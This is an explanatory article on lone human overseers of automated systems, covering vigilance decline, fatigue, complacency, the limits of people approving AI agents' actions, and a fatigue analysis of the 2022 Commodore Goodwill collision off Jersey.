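# Lone Human Overseers of Automated Systems: Workload, Vigilance and Fatigue in Accidents

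## What a lone overseer has to do, and how fatigue and workload interfere

Many automated systems have a lone overseer, the only person watching or approving what the system does at a given moment. Examples include an officer alone on a ship's bridge at night while the autopilot steers, a safety driver in a self-driving test car, and a programmer who approves, one after another, the commands that an AI coding agent proposes to run. The arrangement is cheap, and it usually works because the automation usually does. The danger is that the automation will fail when the overseer is asleep, bored, overloaded or out of practice.

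### The job

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define it as the human activity of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. The name comes from an analogy with a manager who gives general instructions to staff, who turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff.

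Sheridan and Hennessy describe a cycle in which the supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. In *Automation*, Sheridan adds diagnosis between monitoring and intervening. A lone overseer often only monitors, diagnoses and intervenes, because other people chose the route or wrote the program. The overseer also sees the process and acts on it through the computer, so a fault in the display can hide a fault in the process.

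To intervene, an operator has to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. Suppose an automatic controller is filling a tank, and the valve that should close at the full mark sticks open. The tank will overflow in 90 seconds. The operator, busy with something else, notices the level after 30 seconds, then takes another 25 to work out that the valve has stuck and the gauge is not misreading. Deciding to stop the supply pump takes 10 seconds, and reaching the switch and waiting for the flow to stop takes 10 more. The flow stops at 75 seconds, with 15 to spare. If the operator had noticed 20 seconds later and responded just as well, the flow would have stopped at 95 seconds, 5 seconds after the tank began to overflow.

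The time available to the overseer depends on the machine. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, argue that AI agents that hand work to other agents shorten the time between a failure and its consequences and give the supervisor more to follow. They warn against assuming that a system is overseen just because an operator is present, and in the tank example the operator was present both times.

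### Workload and fatigue

Workload is the demand of a task relative to the attention and time a person has for it. Overload occurs when the demand is more than the person can meet, as when three alarms sound at once and each needs a minute's thought. Underload occurs when the demand is so low that attention drifts. Both can occur within minutes of each other, because the overseer of a well-automated system has almost nothing to do until the system fails, and then has a great deal to do.

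Underload matters because the job calls for vigilance, which means paying attention for a long time in order to notice rare events. People tend to get worse at this as a watch goes on, a pattern called the "vigilance decrement" that Norman Mackworth measured in his radar-watch experiments of the 1940s. It is less clear how much underload a given machine causes. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes conflicting findings. In some studies partly automated driving left drivers with a poorly matched workload, while in others the workload was about the same as in ordinary driving.

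Fatigue makes people less attentive and slower to react, according to SWOV's *Fatigue in road traffic*, and it has two broad sources. Sleep-related fatigue comes from short sleep, long hours awake, or working when the body clock favours sleep. LRRB, a road research board in Minnesota, also distinguishes this from task-related fatigue, which comes from the work itself and can affect someone who slept well.

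The body clock runs on a cycle of about a day, set by light and dark. People who normally sleep at night are least alert in the early hours of the morning. Sleeping well beforehand reduces this dip but doesn't remove it, so even a rested officer is less alert during a night watch.

Task-related fatigue can be passive, caused by monotony, or active, caused by sustained demand. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (2021) cites a driving-simulator experiment in which people had the undemanding task of monitoring a car that handled its own speed and steering. Over the session, their pupils shrank, a sign of falling arousal, and their reactions to test sounds tended to slow. They also reported more mind-wandering by the end. Reducing the workload may help when a person is overloaded but do harm when they are bored.

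In practice, these states overlap. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* describes "local sleep", in which small regions of a waking brain briefly show the slow electrical waves of sleep. It becomes more frequent the longer a person is awake, especially in regions that have been working hard. In another simulator study, people who drove for a long time showed these waves in areas that handle vision and movement, and the waves were associated with poorer performance. If this account is right, a hard task and a short night's sleep both increase local sleep, so their effects add up. The review offers local sleep as a better explanation of fatigue than the older idea that work drains "mental resources", which researchers have never been able to define, but it is still a proposal.

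An officer who fails to notice another ship at four in the morning, after three uneventful hours, might have been short of sleep, dulled by monotony or both. The lapse looks the same in each case, so investigators also have to consider sleep histories and biomathematical fatigue models, which are formulas that predict average alertness from sleep, time awake and time of day.

### Complacency

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants, usually after it has worked for a long time. It is distinct from fatigue, since an overseer can be complacent while wide awake, or can be exhausted and miss a failure despite completely distrusting the system.

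Complacency is partly a workload problem, not just idleness. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Checking a machine that is working properly takes time from work that needs doing, and on most days skipping the check does no harm.

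The definition also means that nobody can show a gap in checking was complacent without knowing how often the machine failed and how much checking that rate warranted. This is easy to forget after an accident, when any gap looks complacent. For new systems, the failure rate may not be known.

### What automation leaves behind

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation creates further limits for the overseer, beyond those of body and attention. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) starts from a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and tries to remove them. The designer automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could work out how to give to a machine, often with little thought about how to support them.

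One of those tasks is taking over from the automation, which requires practice. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects, leaving the process swinging around the target. Manual skill fades without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching an automatic controller may have become a novice again. That operator cannot easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own clumsy handling of it. The extra corrections also add workload when the operator has the least capacity to handle it.

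Knowledge also fades, and an overseer needs up-to-date knowledge of what the process is doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An overseer who takes over suddenly doesn't have that time. In the tank example, understanding the situation takes 25 seconds, and it takes longer in a more complex plant.

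The other task left to the operator is monitoring, which Bainbridge thought close to hopeless. Citing Mackworth, she held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms must therefore detect problems instead, but then it is unclear who would notice a broken alarm. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control, in which case even an attentive overseer starts responding late.

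If a company installs a computer because its decisions are faster and better than a person's, the person overseeing it cannot check each decision as it happens and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this task impossible. It was also unpleasant, because it was very boring but carried great responsibility. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to stay through the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

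She recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is safe and cheap, a period of hands-on control in each shift, and simulator practice where hands-on control is not possible. These remedies led to what she called perhaps the final irony, that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training because they hardly ever need a human, so their operators get no practice on the job.

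*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument based on earlier studies and plant experience rather than a new experiment, but it has held up well. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed case studies from three fields and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

### More automation, worse recovery

Bainbridge's argument implies that automating more of a task improves performance in routine operation but worsens it when the automation fails. Onnasch and colleagues tested this in 2014 by combining 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They divided the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They counted a system as more automated if it took over later parts of that sequence or did more within one part.

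Within each experiment, they ranked the versions by degree of automation and by how people performed. They then measured how well the two rankings agreed with Kendall's tau, which runs from +1 for identical rankings to −1 for exactly opposite ones.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
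| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people reported it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the system's state | 11 | −0.29 |

The top two rows show the trade-off that Bainbridge's argument predicts. The workload result is less reliable than its average suggests, because reported workload fell with more automation in six experiments, rose in two and did not change in four.

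Six of the experiments compared a machine that only analysed information with one that also chose what to do. In this group the trade-off was much steeper, with a tau of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. This is probably because people who still choose the action have to keep track of the situation, so they are better prepared when the machine fails. The −0.90 deserves some caution because it comes from at most six experiments, which the researchers singled out after the main analysis.

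There are other reasons not to rely on the exact numbers. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues had to use whether differences were statistically significant. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the same 18 studies, doubt that such data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. The direction of the effect looks solid for laboratory tasks, but any estimate of its size on a ship's bridge or in a working control room is a guess.

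Better displays might reduce this tradeoff. A NASA presentation argues that transparency, or letting the operator see what the automation is doing, can reduce the harm from failures without giving up the benefits. The 2014 analysis found no effect of display design, but it included so few experiments that it could easily have missed one.

### What a second person adds

The obvious protection is another pair of eyes, and the case for it is simple multiplication. Suppose one overseer misses 10% of the events that matter. Out of 1,000 events, 100 get past. Add a second overseer who also misses 10%, and whose misses have nothing to do with the first person's. That person catches 90 of the 100, so the pair misses 10 events in 1,000:

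0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%.

The tenfold reduction in misses from adding a second overseer assumes that the two people fail independently, and two people at the same console mostly don't. They look at the same screen, work the same night and learned from the same instructor. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 events never appear on the display. Both overseers miss all 50. Each still misses 100 in total, so each misses another 50 among the 950 visible events, and by chance about three of those will be the same ones. The pair now misses about 53 events, or 5.3%, so adding the second overseer only roughly halves the misses.

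Having a partner can also make each person check less carefully. Psychologists call this social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when others share responsibility for the result. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, tested this in a laboratory with 36 people doing three tasks modelled on a chemical plant's control room. One task was to cross-check a highly reliable automated process, either as the only responsible operator or alongside a partner. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested for loafing in two experiments, and its subtitle gives the conclusion that four eyes don't see more than two if everyone turns a blind eye. If having a partner raises each person's miss rate from 10% to about 32%, the pair misses 0.32 × 0.32, or about 10%, the same as one person working alone, even if their errors are fully independent.

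A second person helps most when the two have different information or separate duties, and when each knows which checks are theirs. But even when their information and duties largely overlap, a second person helps if the overseer falls asleep. A 10% miss rate is an average over good and bad hours, and in an hour when the overseer is asleep, the rate is 100%. A colleague who is awake brings it back to 10% for that hour and can also wake the sleeper.

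## Mackworth's radar-watch experiments and why detection declines

During the Second World War, radar operators on British aircraft flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching a screen for the small blip of a German submarine. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, these operators were well trained and motivated, yet they missed more and more blips as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to find out why this happened and how long a watch should last. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) dates this request to 1943.

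### The clock test

Mackworth replaced the radar with a simpler display, a six-inch pointer that moved round a plain white face in equal steps, one every second. Occasionally the pointer jumped two steps at once, and the person watching had to report it. The participants were British military personnel, and the watch lasted two hours.

Double jumps were rare. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* reports 12 in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* reports about 12 in half an hour. At the lower rate, about one step in 150 was a double jump.

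Mackworth published his results in 1948, in *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search*. People caught about 84% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, and about 74%, 73% and 72% in the next three. Most of the decline therefore occurred by the second half-hour. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites a review of finer measurements, in which at least half of the eventual loss occurred within 15 minutes and all of it within 20 to 35.

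The half-hour limit that Bainbridge quoted comes from this curve, but it is stricter than the data support. People in their fourth half-hour still caught 72% of the double jumps. Shalev concludes that people cannot maintain performance over long periods, which is fair if "maintain" means staying at the starting level. Whether 72% is good enough depends on the consequences of a miss.

Mackworth also tried to stop the decline. When people watched for 30 minutes, rested for 30 and then watched again, they recovered completely. In another version, waiting for a telephone message while they watched made them worse overall, but they improved sharply when the call came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. A third group had a second display, which showed an aircraft entering a supposed danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had told them to be on high alert when this happened and to expect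 more signals, but the warning had no effect.

Telling people how they were doing also reduced or removed the decline, and so did amphetamine, at least in the short term. The telephone call is the most revealing result. A short message can't rest anyone's eyes, so tired eyes can't be the whole reason people missed double jumps.

### Hits and false alarms

*Beyond detection rate* points out that a detection rate alone doesn't show what has changed in the observer. Observers might report fewer blips because the blips have become harder to tell from the clutter on the screen, or because they see them as well as ever but want to be surer before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by also counting false alarms, which are reports of a signal that wasn't there.

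The theory assumes that each event gives the observer some amount of evidence. Real signals give more on average than clutter does, but the amounts vary, and their values form two overlapping bell curves. The observer picks a threshold and reports everything above it. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The response criterion, written c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between them. A positive c means the observer is cautious about reporting signals.

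Both can be worked out from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations above or below the average, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

Suppose that early in a watch an observer reports 84% of real blips, and also reports 5% of the patches of clutter. The z values are 0.994 and −1.645. Sensitivity is 0.994 + 1.645, or 2.64, and the criterion is −½ × (0.994 − 1.645), or 0.33. An hour later the hit rate has dropped to 74%, for which z is 0.643. What that means depends on the false alarms. (The hit rates match Mackworth's, but the false-alarm rates are invented.)

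| | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the watch | 84% | 5.0% | 2.64 | 0.33 |
| Late, with a stricter criterion | 74% | 2.3% | 2.64 | 0.68 |
| Late, with duller perception | 74% | 9.8% | 1.94 | 0.33 |

An observer who has become stricter reports fewer blips, whether real or mistaken, so false alarms fall from 50 to 23 per thousand patches of clutter. If the observer's perception has dulled instead, blips and clutter are confused more often and false alarms rise to 98 per thousand. Had false alarms stayed at 5%, both sensitivity (d′) and the response criterion (c) would have changed, to 2.29 and 0.50 respectively.

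The two problems need different remedies. Observers who have become too strict about what they report need a reason to report doubtful blips, such as a promise that nobody will blame them for a false alarm. Observers whose perception has dulled need a rest or a clearer display, and the same promise would do little for them except produce more false alarms.

### Which one changes

Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the argument from two 1963 papers that applied this theory to vigilance and reached opposite conclusions. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers became stricter about reporting a signal while their sensitivity held steady, but hits did not fall in that experiment, so there was no decline in detection to explain. Jane Mackworth and a colleague had people watch a clock hand for occasional pauses in its continuous movement and found that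 their sensitivity fell.

The speed of events partly explains the decline. Jane Mackworth later asked people to spot an occasional brighter flash in a series of ordinary ones, and their sensitivity fell over time when the flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly. In 1979 Raja Parasuraman found that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and the observer also had to compare each one with a remembered standard. Noticing that a tone is slightly louder than usual requires this comparison, but noticing a tone inside a burst of noise does not. In all his conditions, observers gave fewer hits and fewer false alarms as time passed, which suggests that they became more reluctant to report a signal.

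A larger analysis then seemed to overturn this. See and colleagues (1995) combined 138 conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of them, with a fairly large average effect of 0.71. They concluded that real loss of perception was much more common than researchers had thought.

This conclusion is doubtful because people in vigilance experiments make very few false alarms. If an observer starts with no false alarms in 200 chances and then becomes stricter, hits fall but false alarms can't, so the formula gives a lower sensitivity even though the observer's sensitivity hasn't changed. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, had already refused to use signal detection measures partly for this reason.

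Thomson and colleagues tested the point by asking people to report words for four-legged animals. One group's list also included lures, animals without four legs, which led to more false alarms. When the researchers compared responses to the targets and the lures, they still found a stricter criterion but no loss of sensitivity. Fraulini and colleagues disputed the argument on several grounds. Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson's group ignored much of the older literature, and note that the claim covers only "modern" tasks, which tend to be short and easy.

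McCarley and Yamani (2021) got around the shortage of false alarms by varying the strength of the signal and plotting how often people reported it at each strength, early and late in the session. If perception dulls, the curve becomes flatter, because people distinguish less sharply between weak and strong signals. If the criterion becomes stricter, the whole curve moves towards stronger signals. If people sometimes miss even the strongest signals, neither change explains it well, and the likely cause is a lapse, when they weren't paying attention at all.

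They found evidence of all three. But when other researchers applied the method to data from a much larger study, lapses better explained the apparent loss of sensitivity. Hemmerich and colleagues report that later work with this approach has confirmed only lapses and the stricter criterion as robust causes. These two probably account for most of the decline in ordinary monitoring, though sensitivity may also fall when events come fast and the judgement is hard. Klein and Feltmate think it would be a mistake to dismiss the loss of sensitivity altogether.

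### Why it happens

One long-standing explanation for why observers lapse or become stricter is that monitoring uses up attention faster than they can restore it. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) made this case in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*. People rate these dull-looking tasks as demanding and are more stressed afterwards. Blood flow in the brain also slows over the watch as performance falls, but not in people who look at the same display with no task to do.

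The effect of speed also fits this account. People do worse when events come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. They have to check each event, so a faster stream means more work. But a ringing telephone shouldn't restore attention that has run out. High ratings of effort are also ambiguous, because staying with a boring task takes effort.

The opposite explanation is that people's minds wander when they have too little to do. *Experimental Studies of Human Vigilance* (Adams, 1963) describes an experiment that supports this. For three hours, 24 people watched a simulated air-defence display with six aircraft symbols and reported when a letter G changed to an F. Half of them also had to decide where the symbol was on the screen and whether its number was odd or even. Both groups tended to respond more slowly as the session went on, but the group that made the extra decision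 slowed down less.

Adding work helps only up to a point, however. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that some observers of complicated displays, with 6 to 36 places where a signal might appear, missed many signals throughout, but their detection rates hardly fell over several hours. In another experiment, people monitored three displays at once, and their detection declined from the first signal. Underload does not explain this decline well, or why faster events worsen detection, since they should make a task less boring. The two theories may each describe part of a range that runs from too little work to too much.

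Gruber (1963), in *Sensory Alternation and Performance in a Vigilance Task*, tested the effect of variety without added difficulty. Eight high-school students watched for a break in a faint line, listened for a break in a faint tone, or switched between the two every 30 minutes. Detection held up when they switched. This fits both the idea that people stop responding to anything unchanging and the idea that one sense rests while the other works, and eight students are too few to settle much.

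A more mechanical explanation is that people briefly stop looking. Jerison and Pickett suggested this in 1963, describing the observer as repeatedly deciding whether to attend to the display. Observers do seem to take small rests when they can. They can relax between events that arrive at regular intervals, and detection gets worse when experimenters make the timing irregular. Someone who looks away makes no reports, correct or false, and in the statistics this can look like a stricter criterion combined with poorer perception. This may be why the two sides argued for so long.

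Lapses occur in both the vigilance decrement and sleep-related fatigue. Researchers who study sleep loss often use the psychomotor vigilance task, in which a person presses a button as soon as a timer appears, usually for ten minutes or less. They generally count any response slower than half a second as a lapse. Lapses become more common after even one short night of sleep, so a sleepy overseer starts the watch already prone to the lapses that time on watch would have produced anyway.

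Finally, people may become stricter about reporting signals because they learn how rare signals are. A practice session usually contains many signals close together, and the watch that follows contains few. Observers at first expect too many, then report fewer until their reports roughly match the true rate. An analysis of 30 published studies found that this adjustment explained a large part of the stricter criterion. People who practise with frequent signals also detect more in later sessions, even when signals are rare. But expectation can't explain the effect of Mackworth's rest breaks, because half an hour away from the clock gives observers no reason to expect more double jumps.

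Klein and Feltmate doubt that any one explanation will replace the others, and think several usually operate together. The effect of expectation is especially worrying for lone overseers, because a reliable machine might fail once a year, while the signal in Mackworth's test came every couple of minutes. An overseer who has learned how rarely the machine fails has good reason to treat an odd reading as another glitch. One remedy, which Gruber lists among those known by 1963, is to mix in artificial signals that the observer must answer as if they were real.

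### The objection that the laboratory exaggerates

Adams doubted how much of this applied to real work. Most experiments copied wartime radar, with one display and a faint signal that vanished almost at once. Newer systems showed letters and numbers that stayed on screen until someone dealt with them. In his air-defence simulation, each changed letter stayed visible for 20 seconds, and people found practically all of them, although they became slower. He concluded that the decline was probably "of little practical consequence for most systems".

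Teichner reached a similar view after comparing 37 studies. With stationary signals, the decline in detection was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. It was larger with moving signals, such as Mackworth's pointer, and he attributed this to tired eyes. He also complained that participants got very little practice. From his own experience as a subject, he suspected that people cared less with each session, which would mean that many experiments partly measured beginners' loss of interest.

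The problem was first noticed in the air, among trained radar operators. They missed more as the flight went on, even though a missed submarine could go on to sink Allied ships. Practice doesn't clearly cure the decline either. In Adams's experiments, the decline within a session was small but reliable, and he did not find that it grew when he ran some people through ten sessions.

His point about lasting signals is sound, but it helps only an overseer who has time to spare. A slow response to a warning that stays on the screen does no harm if the machine can wait, but in the earlier tank example, 20 seconds decided whether the tank overflowed. Laboratory sessions also leave out conditions that would make real watches worse, such as a bad night's sleep and signals that come months apart. The experiments therefore show that detection declines, but they are a poor guide to how much it declines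 in any particular job, and could overstate or understate it. Long simulations of drone supervision come closer to a working shift.

### Watching a machine that watches

Mackworth's observers looked for the signal themselves, whereas an overseer of automation often has to catch signals that a machine misses. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. In a simplified flight simulation, participants kept a moving target centred and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. Sometimes the system failed to respond to a fault, and the participant was supposed to notice and step in.

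The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. Participants with the constant system detected about 33% of its failures, compared with about 82% for those with the varying system. This difference appeared after roughly 20 minutes.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with the engine gauges as the only task. This time people caught nearly all of the failures, whether or not the reliability varied. If boredom had caused the misses in the first experiment, taking away the other two tasks should have made people miss more. A better explanation is the competition between tasks described earlier, since busy people have less reason to look at a machine that behaves the same way for 20 minutes than at one that keeps changing.

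This doesn't mean designers should make automation erratic, since the extra failures would usually do more harm than the extra attention would prevent. The second experiment also doesn't show that a person with a single monitoring task is safe. The session was short and the failures were frequent, and detection declined among Mackworth's observers even though they too had only one thing to watch.

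### Watching AI output

Researchers have begun to look for the same decline in people who check the output of AI systems. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) examined whether people reviewing AI-generated changes to software became habituated, meaning that they responded less to something they had seen many times. The study found signs of habituation in what reviewers did, but the language of their comments did not deteriorate as expected, so a manager who read only the comments could miss the change. Approval rates followed a steady trend, unlike the steep early drop in Mackworth's curve.

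In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who use AI described how they decide what to check. They checked more carefully when the stakes were high and less carefully when they were short of time, uninterested in the task or confident in the AI. Much of this was deliberate, and some was sensible. But some participants noticed only afterwards that their checking had slipped. One programmer said generating everything with AI had made their coding skills rusty, much as Bainbridge would have predicted. Since people can't report lapses they never notice, interviews like these probably understate the problem.

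*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating people between tasks and having them regularly work without AI. For people who approve an agent's actions, it also suggests tracking whether they disagree with the agent less often over time. This is easy to measure but, like a hit rate reported without false alarms, it can't show on its own whether the reviewer has become less vigilant, because disagreement would also fall if the agent improved and the reviewer stayed just as careful. Distinguishing the two requires knowing which outputs were wrong. The simplest way to do this is to plant some errors and count how many the reviewer catches in the first and fourth half-hours.

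## The Commodore Goodwill collision, 2022: how investigators test for fatigue

Laboratory researchers know how long someone has been on watch and can count what they miss, but accident investigators have to work backwards from a single event, often without knowing how the person slept. The report on the Commodore Goodwill collision off Jersey, in the Channel Islands, describes this process unusually openly.

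### The collision

At 05:35 on 8 December 2022, in darkness and clear weather, the freight ship Commodore Goodwill hit the trawler L'Ecume II off the west coast of Jersey. The trawler sank within moments and its three crew died. Jersey investigated jointly with the Bahamas, the freight ship's flag state. The Bahamas Maritime Authority published *Commodore Goodwill v L’Ecume II* (2026) in June 2026, because Jersey's law delayed publication until a criminal case against members of the freight ship's crew had ended.

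The ship was on its regular run from Guernsey to Jersey, on autopilot at 19 knots. A second officer, on duty since 01:00, took charge of the bridge at 04:52. At night he was supposed to have a lookout with him who had no other duties that could interfere. At 05:04 he sent the lookout to breakfast so that the man would be free to help on the car deck in Jersey. The officer was then alone for 18 minutes, during which he saw L'Ecume II coming towards him.

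When the lookout returned at 05:22, the officer pointed out the trawler on the radar. The officer soon turned the ship 7 degrees to starboard, which he thought would be enough, and started the arrival checks. These included a radio call to the coastguard and telephone calls to the engine room and the master. Meanwhile, the lookout checked a second radar and found that the predicted passing distance was zero. He tried to tell the officer but did not interrupt his telephone call. The officer then sent him to uncover the manoeuvring controls at the side of the bridge, which meant facing backwards, and the lookout went without reporting what he had seen.

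At 05:33:19 the vessels were 0.88 nautical miles apart and two minutes from colliding. On radar, their predicted closest approach was 0.06 nautical miles, about 110 metres, which is less than the ship's length. The officer judged this too close and turned slightly further to starboard. Thirty-six seconds later L'Ecume II turned about 10 degrees to port, towards the same side. A deckhand was at the trawler's controls. The skipper was almost certainly in the generator room, probably investigating an electrical fault that affected the watch alarm, which sounds unless the person on the bridge regularly shows that they are awake.

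In the last few seconds, the officer set the autopilot for a turn of about 100 degrees, but the autopilot could move the rudder by only 5 degrees. The lookout, who might have steered by hand, had just come back inside.

The ship's radar warned of a collision, but the bridge team kept the audible alarm muted. At least one of the two radars had been in alarm since the officer took over. The settings did not match how the crew sailed the route, so the alarm was on too often to be a useful sign that something had changed. The master's written orders required a passing distance of at least 1 nautical mile. The officer generally used half a mile for small vessels, and he was comfortable passing L'Ecume II at 0.2 miles.

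The only other person who might have noticed the impending collision was the watch officer in Jersey's operations centre, who was handling vessel traffic, coastguard rescue and safety broadcasts alone, as was normal overnight. The officer went to the toilet at 05:27, where the radio was still audible but the screens were out of sight, and returned at about 05:35, just after the collision. Even an officer at the screens might not have warned the vessels, because they collided outside the area that the traffic service covered. But with only one officer on duty, nobody watched the screens whenever that officer took a break.

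For about 21 of the last 31 minutes, then, the officer was a lone overseer on a ship with 23 crew.

### What investigators ask

Breath tests after the collision showed that nobody on the bridge had been drinking, but no chemical test can detect fatigue. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Evaluation of U.S. Department of Transportation Efforts in the 1990s* (1999) explains that investigators usually have to rely on circumstantial evidence. To attribute an accident to fatigue, they must find both that the person was probably fatigued and that the person behaved as a fatigued person would, in a way that affected the outcome. If an exhausted driver is hit from behind while waiting at a red light, for example, the driver's fatigue did not cause the crash.

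Investigators judge whether someone was likely to be fatigued by reconstructing their sleep and work over about 72 hours. They look at how much the person slept in the last 24 hours, how long they had been awake, what time it was, how regular their schedule was and whether they had a sleep disorder. In a study of 107 truck accidents, the board found that the best predictors of a fatigue-related accident were the length of the driver's last sleep, their total sleep in the previous 24 hours and whether they had slept in separate blocks. This finding may be partly circular, since investigators also use sleep histories to decide which accidents involved fatigue. The person's own account is of limited help because people are poor judges of how sleepy they are.

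Investigators use recordings, instruments and witnesses to establish how a person behaved. A train driver who passes a clearly visible stop signal without braking or speaking may well have been asleep, but one who first argues about the signal over the radio was awake, so the error needs a different explanation. Investigators then have to ask whether a rested person in the same position would have avoided the accident.

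When investigators skip this work, fatigue goes unrecorded. The board searched more than nine years of records in a US railway accident database and found only 18 cases coded as an operator falling asleep. It had blamed fatigue for two train accidents in 1990, in Georgia and California, but the database listed both as failures to obey signals, which correctly described what the crews did but not why they did it.

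### From a rota to a score

The Jersey investigators had the officer's rota but no record of how he had slept. Two second officers split the watches for two weeks at a time. Their standard pattern was four hours on, four off, eight on and eight off. In the two weeks before the collision, they had switched to eight hours on and eight off, which they called "rolling eights", to get more rest. The watches changed at 01:00, 09:00 and 17:00, so an officer who started at 01:00 had finished his previous watch at 17:00 and had to sleep in the evening. Some 24-hour periods contained 16 hours of work and 8 of rest, below the international minimum of 10 hours of rest.

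The investigators asked the consultancy Baines Simmons to assess both rotas with SAFTE-FAST, a commercial biomathematical fatigue model derived from the SAFTE (Sleep, Activity, Fatigue, and Task Effectiveness) model. According to *Fatigue models for applied research in warfighting*, SAFTE came out of a US Army research programme that also restricted 66 people's sleep for a week.

Cleator, Coutts and colleagues (2021), in *Fatigue, Alertness and Risk Prediction for Shift Workers*, pieced together the model's equation from published descriptions:

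E = 100 × R/2,880 + C × [7 + 5 × (2,880 − R)/2,880] + I

E is predicted effectiveness, where 100% is a person at their best. R is the level of an imaginary sleep reservoir, which holds 2,880 units when full. The reservoir loses half a unit for every minute awake, or about 1% of its capacity an hour. Sleep refills it, and it refills faster when the level is low.

C is the effect of the body clock, and t is the time in hours since midnight:

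C = cos[2π(t − 18)/24] + 0.5 × cos[2π(t − 21)/12]

C is lowest at about 04:00 and highest at about 20:00. The part of the main equation in square brackets increases the body clock's effect when the reservoir is low, so an early-morning watch is harder for someone already short of sleep. The body clock also affects how quickly sleep refills the reservoir. When the reservoir is three-quarters full, sleep adds about 2.6 units a minute at 04:00 but only about 1.4 at 18:00. Eight hours off from 17:00 therefore allow less recovery than eight hours off overnight.

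I is sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. It lowers the score by up to 5 points at first and disappears within two hours.

Suppose an officer wakes at 00:15 with 2,420 units in the reservoir, or 84% of its capacity. This starting level is invented to bring the result close to the investigators' figure. By 05:35 he has been awake for 320 minutes and has lost 160 units, which leaves 2,260. Sleep inertia has worn off, and C is −1.10.

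Reservoir: 100 × 2,260/2,880 = 78.5

Body clock: −1.10 × (7 + 5 × 620/2,880) = −8.9

Predicted effectiveness: 78.5 − 8.9 = 69.6%

In this example, the score falls to about 70% only when short sleep and the early hour combine. If the officer had woken with a full reservoir, he would have scored about 86% at 05:35. With the same shortage of sleep, he would have scored about 87% at 18:00.

### The results for the two rotas

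The specialists treated scores below 77% as a sign of elevated fatigue. Both rotas scored below that at the time of the collision, because of the same combination of a short sleep in the previous 24 hours and the time of day.

| Prediction for an average officer at the time of the collision | Rolling eights (the rota in use) | Standard rota |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 69.5% | 71.1% |
| Reaction time, compared with a well-rested person | 43.8% longer | 40.6% longer |
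| Lapses of attention, compared with a well-rested person | 5.3 times as likely | 4.9 times as likely |
| Sleepiness on a nine-point scale | 7.7 | 7.5 |

The four rows amount to a single finding. The effectiveness score tracks the speed of a person's reactions, so someone working at 69.5% of full speed takes 100/69.5, or 1.44, times as long to react. The lapse figures also appear to be converted from the score. A table that the model's inventor, Steven Hursh, published with colleagues in 2008 equates a score of 70 with 5 times as many lapses and a score of 69 with 5.4 times as many.

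The new rota scored 1.6 points worse than the old one, although both second officers said it left them feeling more rested. The difference is too small to show that they were wrong, but it suggests that going back to the standard rota would not have solved the problem, which was that two people were sharing watches around the clock.

A score of 69.5% is normal for night work, although the 2008 table equates 70 with a blood alcohol level of 0.08%. A person who sleeps eight hours every night, gets up at 07:00 and stays awake until 04:00 scores 70. When Cleator and colleagues modelled tunnellers working 12-hour nights in London, more than half of a typical night shift fell below 70.

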